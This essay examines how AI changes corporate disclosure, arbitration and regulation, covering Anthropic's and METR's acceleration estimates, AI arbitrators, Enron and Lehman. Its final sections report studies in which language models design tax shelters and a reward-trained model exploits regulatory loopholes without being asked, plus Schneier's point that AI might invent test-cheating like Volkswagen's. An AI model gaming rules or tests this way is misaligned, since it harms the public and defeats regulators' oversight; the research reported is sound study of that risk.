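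Software that measures the tone of financial reports at first often used a general word list from Harvard, which suits these reports badly because it treats words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. In 2011 the finance professors Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance, which became widely used in investors' software. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the new list's publication to test whether companies write for machines. It compared companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads with companies whose reports attracted few, before and after 2011. If the companies with many automated downloads were writing for software, they should have begun to avoid words on the new list, but not similar words that appeared only on the Harvard list.

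The new list's negative words did become rarer as automated downloads rose. According to NBER's summary, they fell by 0.1 percentage points of all the words in a report for each one-standard-deviation increase in the share of downloads that were automated. Loughran and McDonald had found that negative words made up about 1.4% of an average annual report, so in a report of 50,000 words, companies were removing about 50 of 700, or roughly one in 14. Companies with many machine readers also formatted their reports so that software could extract tables more easily. This effect was larger, at 0.24 standard deviations.

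Comparing the two groups before and after 2011 makes it hard to attribute the result to a lasting difference between them. The comparison doesn't show that the missing words misled anyone, since some companies may have replaced them with more exact ones. But Cao writes in a summary of the published paper that the effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance or faced less risk of lawsuits, which looks more like persuasion than tidier writing. Cao and colleagues found something similar in speech. At companies with many machine readers, managers' speech scored as more positive and excited when analysed with software.

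Swapping in a synonym is less likely to mislead a language model than a program that counts words. But a company can now test its drafts on the same models that investors use. Suppose a model scores a report's outlook from 0 to 100, and different wordings of the same facts typically move the score by 2 points. A company that has software write 200 such versions and files the highest-scoring one can expect to gain about 5.5 points. Investors could allow for this if every company did it, but they would have trouble telling a company that filed the best of 200 drafts from one that had better news.

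Advisers already sell help with writing disclosures for machines. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) recommends describing risks specifically and using the same name for the same thing throughout, which would make a report clearer for human readers too. Writing for machines becomes a problem when a company tries to improve the score they give its report by changing things other than the facts.

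### Do prices take in more of what companies publish?

Investors used to miss important changes in company reports. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared each American company's report with its previous one. Companies that changed the wording substantially tended to do badly afterwards, yet their share prices hardly moved when the reports came out. An investor who bet against these companies and bought those whose wording had changed little would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual risk measures explain. The changes were public, but few people compare two long documents line by line, a task software can do in seconds.

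Language models also seem good at cutting padding. Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev used ChatGPT to summarise the parts of annual reports in which managers discuss results. The summaries were often more than 70% shorter, and their tone explained the stock market's reaction better than the tone of the full text did.

The most direct evidence that AI affects prices comes from days when ChatGPT stopped working. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading fell during outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Trades also moved prices less, which suggests that fewer traders had useful information. Share prices better anticipated later results at companies whose trading fell most during outages, where investors probably relied most on AI. The timing of outages is unrelated to any one company's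 news, so this is fairly good evidence that AI helps investors use information, though that information includes much more than company reports.

Better readers can also discourage disclosure. Cao and Chen warn in *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2025) that AI tools can work out a company's strategy from job advertisements, earnings calls and other material that managers had thought harmless. This is why, in the earlier example, the cost of publishing rises from 15 to 25 and the company worth 60 stays silent.

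### What Anthropic told investors about its own research

In the autumn of 2026, investors could compare several accounts of whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In August, a public risk report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version it showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to 2.

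Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended filing on November 2, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic concluded in a document about its newest model, dated November 9, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in another amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both conclusions can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

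An investor could learn Anthropic's conclusion from the filing and had some reason to believe it, because buyers can sue over a false statement in such a document. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that even an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The offer was also large, with Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) putting 825 million shares on sale at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion in all. But the announcement gave no figure for the acceleration, so an investor couldn't compare it with later results as they could a revenue forecast. The SEC doesn't check such claims, and according to the filing's cover, no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

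Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind METR's report of November 5. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Using Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

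An investor can examine that calculation but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress, which an investor would particularly want to see.

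The unravelling argument, which takes withheld information as a sign of bad news, doesn't help much here, because Anthropic had a believable reason to hide the evidence whatever it showed. It also isn't clear what would count as bad news, since faster research might frighten someone worried about safety and please someone who wants Anthropic to beat its competitors. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and readers can learn much more from that than from an unmarked omission.

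Financial auditors also see confidential records and publish little more than an opinion. Investors can rely on it because auditors work to published standards and a regulator inspects them. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat, but it has no such standards to apply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify.

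Published reasoning still has some value without a standard. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and imprecise survey. In its November review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic's own estimate was already close to 2.

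### How to tell better reading from better spin

So far the gains from machine reading look larger than the losses. Removing 50 negative words from an annual report does limited harm, and in the one study that could isolate AI's effect, it seems to have made prices more informative. That could change now that companies can test every draft. Figures should hold up better than tone, because auditors can't check tone, but they can check a revenue figure, and courts can punish a false one.

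*Lazy Prices* found that share prices took months to reflect changes in the wording of company reports. Researchers could repeat the study on reports from 2024 onwards. If prices now react within a day, machine reading has made disclosure more useful. Researchers could also reword reports without changing any facts and give both versions to the models that investors use. If the valuations differ by 1%, tuning reports for machine readers is only a nuisance, but a 10% difference would give companies a strong reason to spend money on wording.

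To find out whether people are losing the ability to understand company reports, researchers could give analysts reports from different years, without AI help, and ask which companies would miss a debt payment or correct their accounts within two years. They would have to hide the companies' names and give the same task to language models trained before the outcomes were known. If both groups did better on newer reports, the reports would be getting clearer. If the models did better but the analysts did worse, the reports would still be informative, but investors without a good model would have to rely on someone else to interpret them.

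## Whether private and automated dispute resolution leaves courts enough published cases

When a court explains why a buyer could reject a late delivery, thousands of other firms can adjust their contracts without paying for a lawsuit themselves. The law requires companies to publish their accounts for investors, but it doesn't require firms to take their disputes to court. If they settle privately, nobody else learns how a judge would have decided. AI arbitrators could make private decisions much cheaper. More people would then get a decision, but courts might publish fewer of the rulings that everyone else relies on.

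### What a court produces

Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, asked whether a free market could do the work of public courts. They pointed out that a court both decides who wins a dispute and creates a precedent, a published decision that later courts follow and other people use to predict outcomes. A jury verdict only decides the dispute, and a statute only does something similar to creating a precedent.

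They thought a market could supply decisions quite well. Both sides have to agree on a private judge, so a judge known for bias gets no work. The main difficulty is that a party who expects to lose may reject every judge the other side suggests. Contracts can prevent this by setting out in advance how the parties will choose an arbitrator, but this usually works only because public courts enforce such contracts.

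Precedents are much harder to sell. Suppose two firms disagree about the meaning of a common clause in supply contracts. A court ruling would cost them $50,000 more than arbitration, but it would settle what the clause means and save 1,000 later parties $200 each, for a net public gain of $150,000. If each firm expects to face the question once more, though, the ruling saves the two of them only $400, so they choose arbitration. The later parties could cover the extra cost by paying $50 each, but most of them don't yet know that they will need the ruling.

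An insurer that expects to be in 300 of those later disputes would save $60,000, so it would pay for a ruling, but it wants one in its own favour. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter described how such "repeat players" settle the cases they might lose and fight the ones likely to set precedents that help them. The precedents that private parties pay for may therefore favour big firms.

Private judges have little reason to supply precedents either. Rivals can copy a judge's explanation without paying for it, and clearer law means fewer disputes to judge. Landes and Posner considered whether judges might publish their reasons to advertise their competence, but noted that the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of arbitrators, didn't. Some good rules would also drive away customers. For example, if the best rule makes airlines pay for all damage from sonic booms,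 no airline will agree to a judge who applies it.

They made an exception for close-knit associations, which can charge their members for the cost of making rules. The cotton tribunals that write down their reasons fit this exception, as do New York's maritime arbitrators, who have published awards for decades.

### How disputes left the courts

A 1925 federal law made American courts enforce agreements to arbitrate. From the 1980s the Supreme Court applied it to more kinds of claim, including those under employment and competition law, and in 2011 it let companies use arbitration clauses to stop customers from suing as a group. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated that mandatory arbitration covered about 2% of workers in 1992 and 56% of non-union private-sector workers by 2017.

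Over a similar period, the share of federal civil cases that ended in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002, Galanter found. This decline is weak evidence that precedents are drying up, although people often cite it. Many cases that once went to trial now settle or end when a judge rules on the papers. Judges often publish opinions when they rule this way, whereas juries give no reasons. Federal appeals courts also chose to label more than four-fifths of their opinions as non-precedential, so they were very unlikely to be short of cases.

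Arbitration has also spread unevenly. In 2008 Theodore Eisenberg, Geoffrey Miller and Emily Sherwin found that large telecoms and financial companies required arbitration in more than three-quarters of their consumer contracts, but in fewer than a tenth of the contracts they negotiated with other businesses. So the supply of precedents about deals between big companies looks fairly safe. A shortage is more likely in consumer and employment law, where one side writes the contract.

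In those fields, arbitration often produces no decision at all, even a private one. The law professor Cynthia Estlund estimated in 2018 that more than 98% of the claims one would expect workers bound by arbitration clauses to bring never reached an arbitrator. Another law professor, Myriam Gilles, warned in 2016 that legal doctrine in heavily arbitrated fields would stop developing. Her warning was largely a prediction, and government agencies and workers without arbitration clauses can still sue.

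Disputes between investors and their stockbrokers are the closest thing to a test of whether private dispute resolution leaves courts enough cases. Almost all of these disputes moved to arbitration after a Supreme Court decision in 1987, and arbitrators usually explain an award only if both sides ask. Courts have since had few chances to rule on what a broker owes a customer. Some new law came from a regulator instead, when the SEC wrote a rule on the subject in 2019. Regulators can fill such gaps, but they may be slow to notice them without published cases to read.

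English law offers a partial remedy by letting a party ask a court to review an arbitrator's ruling on a point of law, unless the contract excludes this, as many do. In 2016 John Thomas, then the most senior judge in England and Wales, argued that courts heard too few of these appeals and that arbitration was holding back the development of commercial law. Parliament kept the rule unchanged when it revised the arbitration statute in 2025.

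Some American companies have gone back to the courts to avoid the fees for arbitrating thousands of separate claims. In 2019 about 6,000 delivery workers filed individual arbitration claims against DoorDash, which owed a fee of $1,900 on each. The total was more than $11 million before any hearing. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause for consumers in 2021, after facing some 75,000 arbitration claims. Cheap AI arbitration could reverse this. At $50 a claim, DoorDash would have owed about $300,000, and a company in its position would have much less reason to prefer a court.

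### An award that AI drafts and a person signs

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided from documents without a hearing. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey helped build it.

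Both sides must agree to use the system. They upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the AI summarises these for the parties to correct. A human arbitrator then reviews the AI's analysis of the main issues, and the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator can change before issuing it. The parties see the summaries but not the analysis or the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. A losing party therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator changed the AI's draft.

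The association advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, but doesn't say how many cases its figures come from. It gave Bloomberg Government a higher estimate of the time saved. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, had spoken of a flood of requests to use the tool, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had issued no awards by March, partly because both sides have to consent. A party that expects to lose or gains from delay has no reason to agree to a faster process.

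The American Arbitration Association has since opened the system to commercial disputes, but still only those with two parties that are decided on documents alone. Its *Release Notes* from July 2026 limit the system to claims for money and list some remaining faults. In some cases, for example, the case highlights page may wrongly state that the claimant filed no position statement. The arbitrator should catch this mistake, but only if they read the documents as well as the summary.

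In March the association also announced a simulator that gives one party a non-binding decision based on that party's submission alone. The simulator may reduce the number of precedents more than the arbitrator does. Suppose a claimant seeks $100,000 and a lawsuit would cost each side $15,000. The claimant puts the chance of winning at 70% and won't settle for less than $55,000. The defendant puts the claimant's chance at 35% and won't pay more than $50,000, so they go to court. If good predictions move their estimates to 55% and 45%, the claimant will accept $40,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000. They settle, which is better for both of them, and no judge writes an opinion. A simulator that uses only one side's submission might do less to bring their estimates together.

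### Awards that courts have reviewed

In the first known case of a court annulling an award because of AI, the arbitrator had used a tool on his own, not the association's system. A Quebec provider of accommodation for adults had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority, and the arbitrator held that the provider had missed a 90-day deadline. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec Court Weighs In on AI Use in Arbitration*, he relied on five sources that didn't exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award) and a labour tribunal decision that didn't support his point.

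In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside. It reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own reasoned decision, and that an arbitrator who relies on invented authorities without checking them has in effect let someone else decide. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* stresses that the court didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. The award might have survived if the arbitrator had checked his sources, or if the false ones had been peripheral.

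American courts would find it harder to do the same, because federal law lets them cancel arbitration awards for misconduct, bias or arbitrators exceeding their powers, but generally not for bad reasoning. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted whether one invented citation would be enough. A customer of the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to cancel an award that he believed ChatGPT had written, but the court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. His evidence was also weak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) notes that part of it was ChatGPT's own opinion that the award looked AI-generated.

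California has gone further than Quebec. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) records that a law enacted on September 30, 2026 prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association had opposed the bill unless it was amended, and in July it was already refusing binding AI cases in California. Horton thinks federal arbitration law might override a complete state ban on AI. A court ruling on that question would at least set a precedent about arbitration.

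### Online platforms, token holders and AI clerks

Software was deciding small disputes long before language models existed. By the early 2010s, eBay's system was handling about 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, roughly 90% of them without an employee's involvement. Few of these people would have gone to court over a $70 camera, so courts lost hardly any precedents to the system. eBay can enforce its decisions because it controls the seller's account and often the payment.

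Blockchain systems keep shared ledgers that no single company controls, so their judges have to come from elsewhere. Kleros, which began hearing cases in 2018, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its digital tokens. The jurors vote on the evidence, and those who vote with the majority earn a fee and some of the minority's tokens. This rewards jurors for predicting one another's votes. Suppose a juror gains $20 if she votes with the majority and loses $20 otherwise. She thinks the seller is right, but sees a 60% chance that most jurors will side with the buyer. On average, she would gain $4 by voting for the buyer and lose $4 by voting for the seller. Jurors can predict the vote from a clear written rule or a known past decision, so the system works best on questions that somebody has already answered.

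Kleros has relied on ordinary courts as well. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced a human arbitrator's award in a lease dispute, which the arbitrator had based on a Kleros vote. Some blockchain businesses may prefer human arbitrators from the start. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026) announced a panel for such businesses in July.

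Public courts are using AI too, and they publish many of their decisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes a Los Angeles pilot of an AI clerk for judges, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports similar pilots in at least nine other states. An early version of California's bill would have made judges disclose when they relied on AI. Legislators replaced this requirement with a periodic review of the guidance for judges.

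### What cheap decisions are worth

In *Is Adjudication a Public Good?*, Ware (2013) describes courts as a service that taxpayers heavily subsidise. He would like governments to spend a significantly larger share of their budgets on courts but doubts they will, so he recommends arbitration as the private alternative to crowded courts. On this view, when two firms arbitrate, judges have more time for other people's cases.

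Many of the disputes that AI could decide would never have reached a judge. A subcontractor who is owed $8,000 won't spend $15,000 on a lawsuit but might spend $2,000 on AI arbitration. Suppose an AI arbitrator decides 1,000 disputes, of which 100 would otherwise have gone to court. If one court case in 50 produces a useful precedent, the public loses two precedents. If each is worth $200,000 to later parties, as in the earlier example, the loss is $400 for each dispute the AI decides, which is probably worth accepting. If 500 of the 1,000 would have gone to court, the loss is $2,000 for each dispute, and AI arbitration looks much less worthwhile. Landes and Posner thought that arbitration mostly dealt with disputes in which the rules were clear and only the facts were in doubt. If that is still true, the disputes that leave the courts are those least likely to have produced a useful precedent.

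Arbitrators could also publish their awards. The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs a large arbitration court, began in 2019 to allow publication after two years unless a party objects. The best example of what publication can do is a 2024 decision by an online public tribunal in British Columbia, which hears small claims and posts its decisions. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about a fare. No firm would have paid for a full trial over that sum. The decision binds no other court, but lawyers around the world have cited it because hardly anyone else had ruled on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

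AI could also make court rulings cheaper. If the extra cost of a ruling on the disputed clause fell from $50,000 to $5,000, the two firms would still choose arbitration, because the ruling is worth only $400 to them. Taxpayers could then get the ruling by contributing $4,600 instead of $49,600, but someone would still have to decide to spend public money on it.

If AI let judges give full reasons in every case, there might even be too many precedents. Landes and Posner worried that competing private judges would produce a confusing mass of conflicting rulings, and a public court system with ten times as many opinions could have the same problem. Software could read them all and report the pattern, but a small firm's lawyer would then have to trust its account of the law, even though every opinion was in plain English.

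### Learning from the cases that AI displaces

The AI Arbitrator learned from awards written by people who applied court-made law. That material need not run out soon. In an earlier article, Landes and Posner treated precedents as a stock of capital that slowly wears out. If a field has 1,000 useful precedents and 5% go out of date each year, courts need to add 50 a year to keep the number steady. If they add only 20, about 760 remain after ten years, and the number eventually settles at 400. Lawyers might notice little for a decade, then find that precedents are missing on new technology and new kinds of contract, where both people and AI need them most. A capable model can reason from statutes and general principles when it has no close precedent, as a good judge does. But its answer binds only the parties to the dispute, and a trader can't rely on a court to agree with it.

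A model that trains on its own output could also hide disagreement. Suppose human arbitrators have split 60 to 40 on a question about delay in building work. If the model always drafts the more common answer and arbitrators reverse one draft in ten, the awards will split 90 to 10. The next version of the model would then train on awards that make the question look nearly settled, although nobody has found a better argument for either side. In public courts, a visible split among lower courts is one of the main reasons a higher court takes up a question.

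Landes and Posner thought that private judges would produce too few precedents because nobody could own one. AI partly changes this, because a provider that trains a model on confidential awards owns something very similar. It can sell decisions informed by thousands of past cases without showing anyone the cases, so it has a commercial reason to collect careful reasoning. The provider's software would then draw on a body of private case law that outsiders couldn't read. The provider's customers might get consistent decisions, but a firm drafting a contract couldn't look up the rule, and a legislator who would object to the rule might never learn that it existed.

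Publishing the awards with names removed would prevent much of this. Providers have little reason to publish voluntarily, since a rival could train on the awards. Legislators could make publication a condition of court enforcement, without which an arbitrator's award is worth much less.

### Counting the missing precedents

Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* suggests that businesses testing the system might track its speed, its fees, the quality of its awards and how often losing parties challenge them. These measures make sense for the businesses, but they leave out the effect on everyone else.

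Researchers could look for that effect by measuring the age of the cases judges cite. If the median age of citations in employment opinions has risen from 10 to 15 years since arbitration spread, but hasn't changed in fields that companies still litigate, judges are probably relying on old employment precedents for lack of new ones. Researchers would have to allow for new statutes, which make old cases irrelevant. They could also ask lawyers every few years to predict the outcomes of the same invented disputes. If the predictions increasingly diverge in heavily arbitrated fields but not elsewhere, the law in those fields is becoming less clear, however many opinions courts publish.

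Providers hold the rest of the evidence. They could report how many AI-assisted cases they decide, how large the claims are, and what the parties would have done otherwise. They could also record how often the human arbitrator changes the outcome proposed in the AI's draft. A low figure could mean that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators have stopped checking. To find out which, a provider could give some arbitrators old cases with a serious error planted in the draft, and give others the same documents with no draft. If those who saw the faulty drafts reached the wrong result much more often, the arbitrators' review would be adding little.

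## Whether written rules can bind firms that search for ways around them

If fewer disputes reach the courts, more of the law has to come from legislators and regulators, who write it before they know the cases. They can write a rule, which fixes in advance what people may do, or a principle, which states an aim and leaves someone to apply it later. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a principle. (Lawyers usually call principles "standards", but an accounting standard can contain both rules and principles.) A firm can obey a rule and still defeat its aim. That is harder with a principle, but the firm may not know in advance what the principle requires.

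### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and principles. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to decide what it should require before any case arises. A principle costs more to use, because everyone who obeys or applies it has to work that out again. If a rule costs $1,000,000 more to write than a principle but saves $500 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 2,000 cases. Rules therefore suit things that happen often, such as filing a tax return.

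AI could raise or lower the number of cases the rule needs to pay for itself. If software can tell a firm what a principle probably requires, the rule might save only $50 a case and need 20,000 cases. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* similarly argues that the uncertainty of principles matters less as computers get better at finding and predicting the law. But AI could also cut the extra cost of writing the rule to $100,000, which would bring the number back to 2,000.

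This arithmetic leaves out gaps in the rule. Suppose a firm exploits a gap in one case in 100, costing the public $20,000 each time. That averages $200 a case, so the rule saves only $300 a case and needs about 3,300 cases to recover the cost of writing it. If AI helps firms find gaps and the share rises to three in 100, the average loss is $600 a case, and the rule loses money on average even if it cost little to write.

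### Enron's 3%

A company must normally include in its accounts the debts of any business it controls. In the 1990s American accountants made an exception for entities that a company set up for a particular deal. The company could leave such an entity out if independent investors controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital, at real risk of loss. The SEC's staff had called 3% a minimum and said that the right figure depended on the circumstances, but companies treated 3% as enough.

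Enron, which also booked profits from its own forecasts, used this test to hide debt. It shared a partnership called JEDI with California's public pension fund, and in 1997 the fund agreed to sell its half for $383 million. To keep JEDI's debts out of its accounts, Enron needed a new independent partner. It set up an entity called Chewco, which raised $240 million from a bank loan that Enron guaranteed, $132 million from JEDI itself and $11.5 million in what Enron called outside equity, almost exactly 3% of the total.

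No outsider wanted to invest, so a bank lent nearly all of the $11.5 million, using documents that let the bank call the money a loan and Enron call it an investment. The bank also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. That left less than $5 million at risk, or about 1.3%, so Chewco failed the test. Enron still left Chewco out of its accounts from 1997 until March 2001, and that November it announced it would correct them. Including Chewco and JEDI added $628 million to Enron's reported debt for 2000 and cut four years of profits by about $405 million.

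Enron broke the rule, and a better auditor might have caught it. But Enron could probably have hidden the same debt legally, while guaranteeing most of the money, if the manager hadn't worked for Enron and another $6.6 million had truly been at risk.

American standard setters replaced the 3% test in 2003 with one based on who would bear most of an entity's expected losses. Banks soon got around that too, by paying outside investors to absorb the first few million dollars of any loss. On a billion-dollar entity that rarely lost anything, those first few million could be most of the *expected* loss, even though the bank would still bear nearly all of a catastrophic loss.

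### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers exploited a different threshold. Banks often borrow for a few days through a repo, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back at a slightly higher price. Accountants treat an ordinary repo as a loan, but under the American rule it could count as a sale if the cash was too little to replace the securities should the other side fail to return them. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 in cash, compared with perhaps $102 in an ordinary repo, and recorded a sale. Anton Valukas, who investigated the collapse for the bankruptcy court, wrote in a passage quoted by Institutional Investor that accounting rules permitted this because of the extra collateral, though he left open whether Lehman had met every technical condition.

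Suppose a bank has $2,000 of assets and $100 of its owners' money, a ratio of 20. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over $210 of securities for $200 in cash and uses the cash to repay other debts. If it records the exchange as a sale, its assets fall to about $1,800 and its ratio to 18. A few days into the next quarter, it borrows again and buys the securities back. Investors see only the figures for the last day of the quarter.

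Lehman removed about $50 billion of assets in this way at the end of its second quarter of 2008 and reported a net leverage ratio of 12.1 instead of 13.9. No American law firm would confirm that the deals were true sales, so Lehman got an opinion under English law from a firm in London. Lehman's financial controller thought the deals had no substance and warned two successive finance chiefs about them.

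Lehman told investors in its published accounts that it treated repos as loans. Even if Repo 105 complied with the accounting rule, it violated the general duty not to mislead investors. A principle can therefore cover a gap in a rule, but nobody applied this one until after Lehman failed.

### Northern Rock's adequate resources

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks before the crisis, relied heavily on principles, such as requirements that firms keep adequate financial resources and take reasonable care in managing their risks. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, made loans lasting up to 25 years but got less than a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers. It raised most of the rest in financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, the bank couldn't replace the money falling due. It turned to the Bank of England for emergency support in September,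 savers queued outside its branches, and the government nationalised it the following February.

The principles didn't specify how long a bank should be able to survive if its funding markets closed. Northern Rock's directors later said they hadn't foreseen all those markets closing at once. The FSA could have told the bank that its resources were inadequate, but it had planned full reviews three years apart, and its own investigation found that its staff had done too little analysis. The principle failed because nobody worked out what it required. In 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. That seems unfair to Northern Rock, which wasn't hiding how it raised money.

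Regulators have since written a rule requiring large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. They still use principles elsewhere, including in the 2026 American guidance on bank models.

### AI that searches for gaps

Enron and Lehman needed expensive lawyers and accountants to design these deals. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether language models could do similar work. The researchers collected 36 known American tax shelters, mostly from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. The researchers gave two models the relevant legal texts, a client's circumstances and the client's goals, but none of the shelter's steps. A tax expert then graded the models' plans. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working plan in 11 of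 the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably do much better.

One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. A taxpayer owns, say, 90% of a fund that makes two opposite bets, so one gains $100 when the other loses $100. The fund first closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer $90 of the loss. The other investors then put in enough money to cut the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports only $10 of the gain. The fund breaks even, but the taxpayer can deduct a net $80. American law restricts such paired bets, mainly by delaying the deduction while the winning side stays open. The plan avoids the restriction by closing both sides within the year. The other investors have to report an extra $80, so the plan pays only if they face lower taxes than the taxpayer.

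The expert judged the plan only against the legal texts in the prompt. American courts can also reject a deal that has no real economic effect apart from saving tax, so a judge might still refuse the deduction.

Models were worse at spotting plans that don't work. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each shelter so that it would fail, Claude Sonnet 4 still called 20 of the 36 legally viable, and OpenAI's o3 called 12 viable.

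In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked to. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 drawn from real regulations with the amendments that later closed their loopholes removed. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, read each system's rules and how points were scored, then wrote a plan. A second model worked out what the plan would achieve, and the researchers trained Qwen3-30B to score higher. Whenever a loophole worked, they added a patch banning it and continued training.

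In the airline ticket simulation, the model scored points for reaching a destination cheaply. It proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, with only hand luggage because the airline would send checked bags to the final stop. The plan touched on nine of the ten amendments the researchers had removed. Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments were meant to close.

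That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because loopholes that regulators have already closed are usually public knowledge, and the model may have read about many of them before the experiment. Sampling many plans from the same model without the extra training found 54%. On invented rules with planted loopholes, the extra training gave no advantage over the best simpler method. The training seems to have made the model more persistent in applying what it knew, but there is less evidence that it made the model more inventive.

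The results on defences are more worrying. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the number found. The models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to score well. When asked to check its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes. Liu and colleagues continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding new loopholes to the end, often because a patch had banned the wording of a trick but not the trick itself.

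These results come from simulations with simplified rules and no courts. A smaller test, *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), avoided serious scenarios because safety training might have changed the models' answers. Neither the simulations nor this test shows how often deployed AI agents exploit gaps in real regulations.

### Schneier's race between search and repair

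The security expert Bruce Schneier expects AI systems to find loopholes faster than governments can respond. He compares a tax code to software, loopholes to bugs, and accountants to hackers. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, warned that the IRS couldn't cope with dozens of new loopholes at once, let alone thousands. He added that harm can occur without anyone intending it. In 2015 regulators caught Volkswagen using software that recognised an emissions test and cut the car's pollution only while the test ran. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, but an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test might invent the same trick, and its owner might never find out.

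The argument depends on how quickly firms find gaps in a law and how quickly the legislature closes them. Suppose firms take five years to find a usable gap and the legislature takes three years to close it, after which firms start looking for the next. The law then has an open gap for three years in every eight, or 38% of the time. If AI cuts the search to a month but the legislature still takes three years, the law has an open gap 97% of the time. If the legislature could also act within a month, the figure would be 50%.

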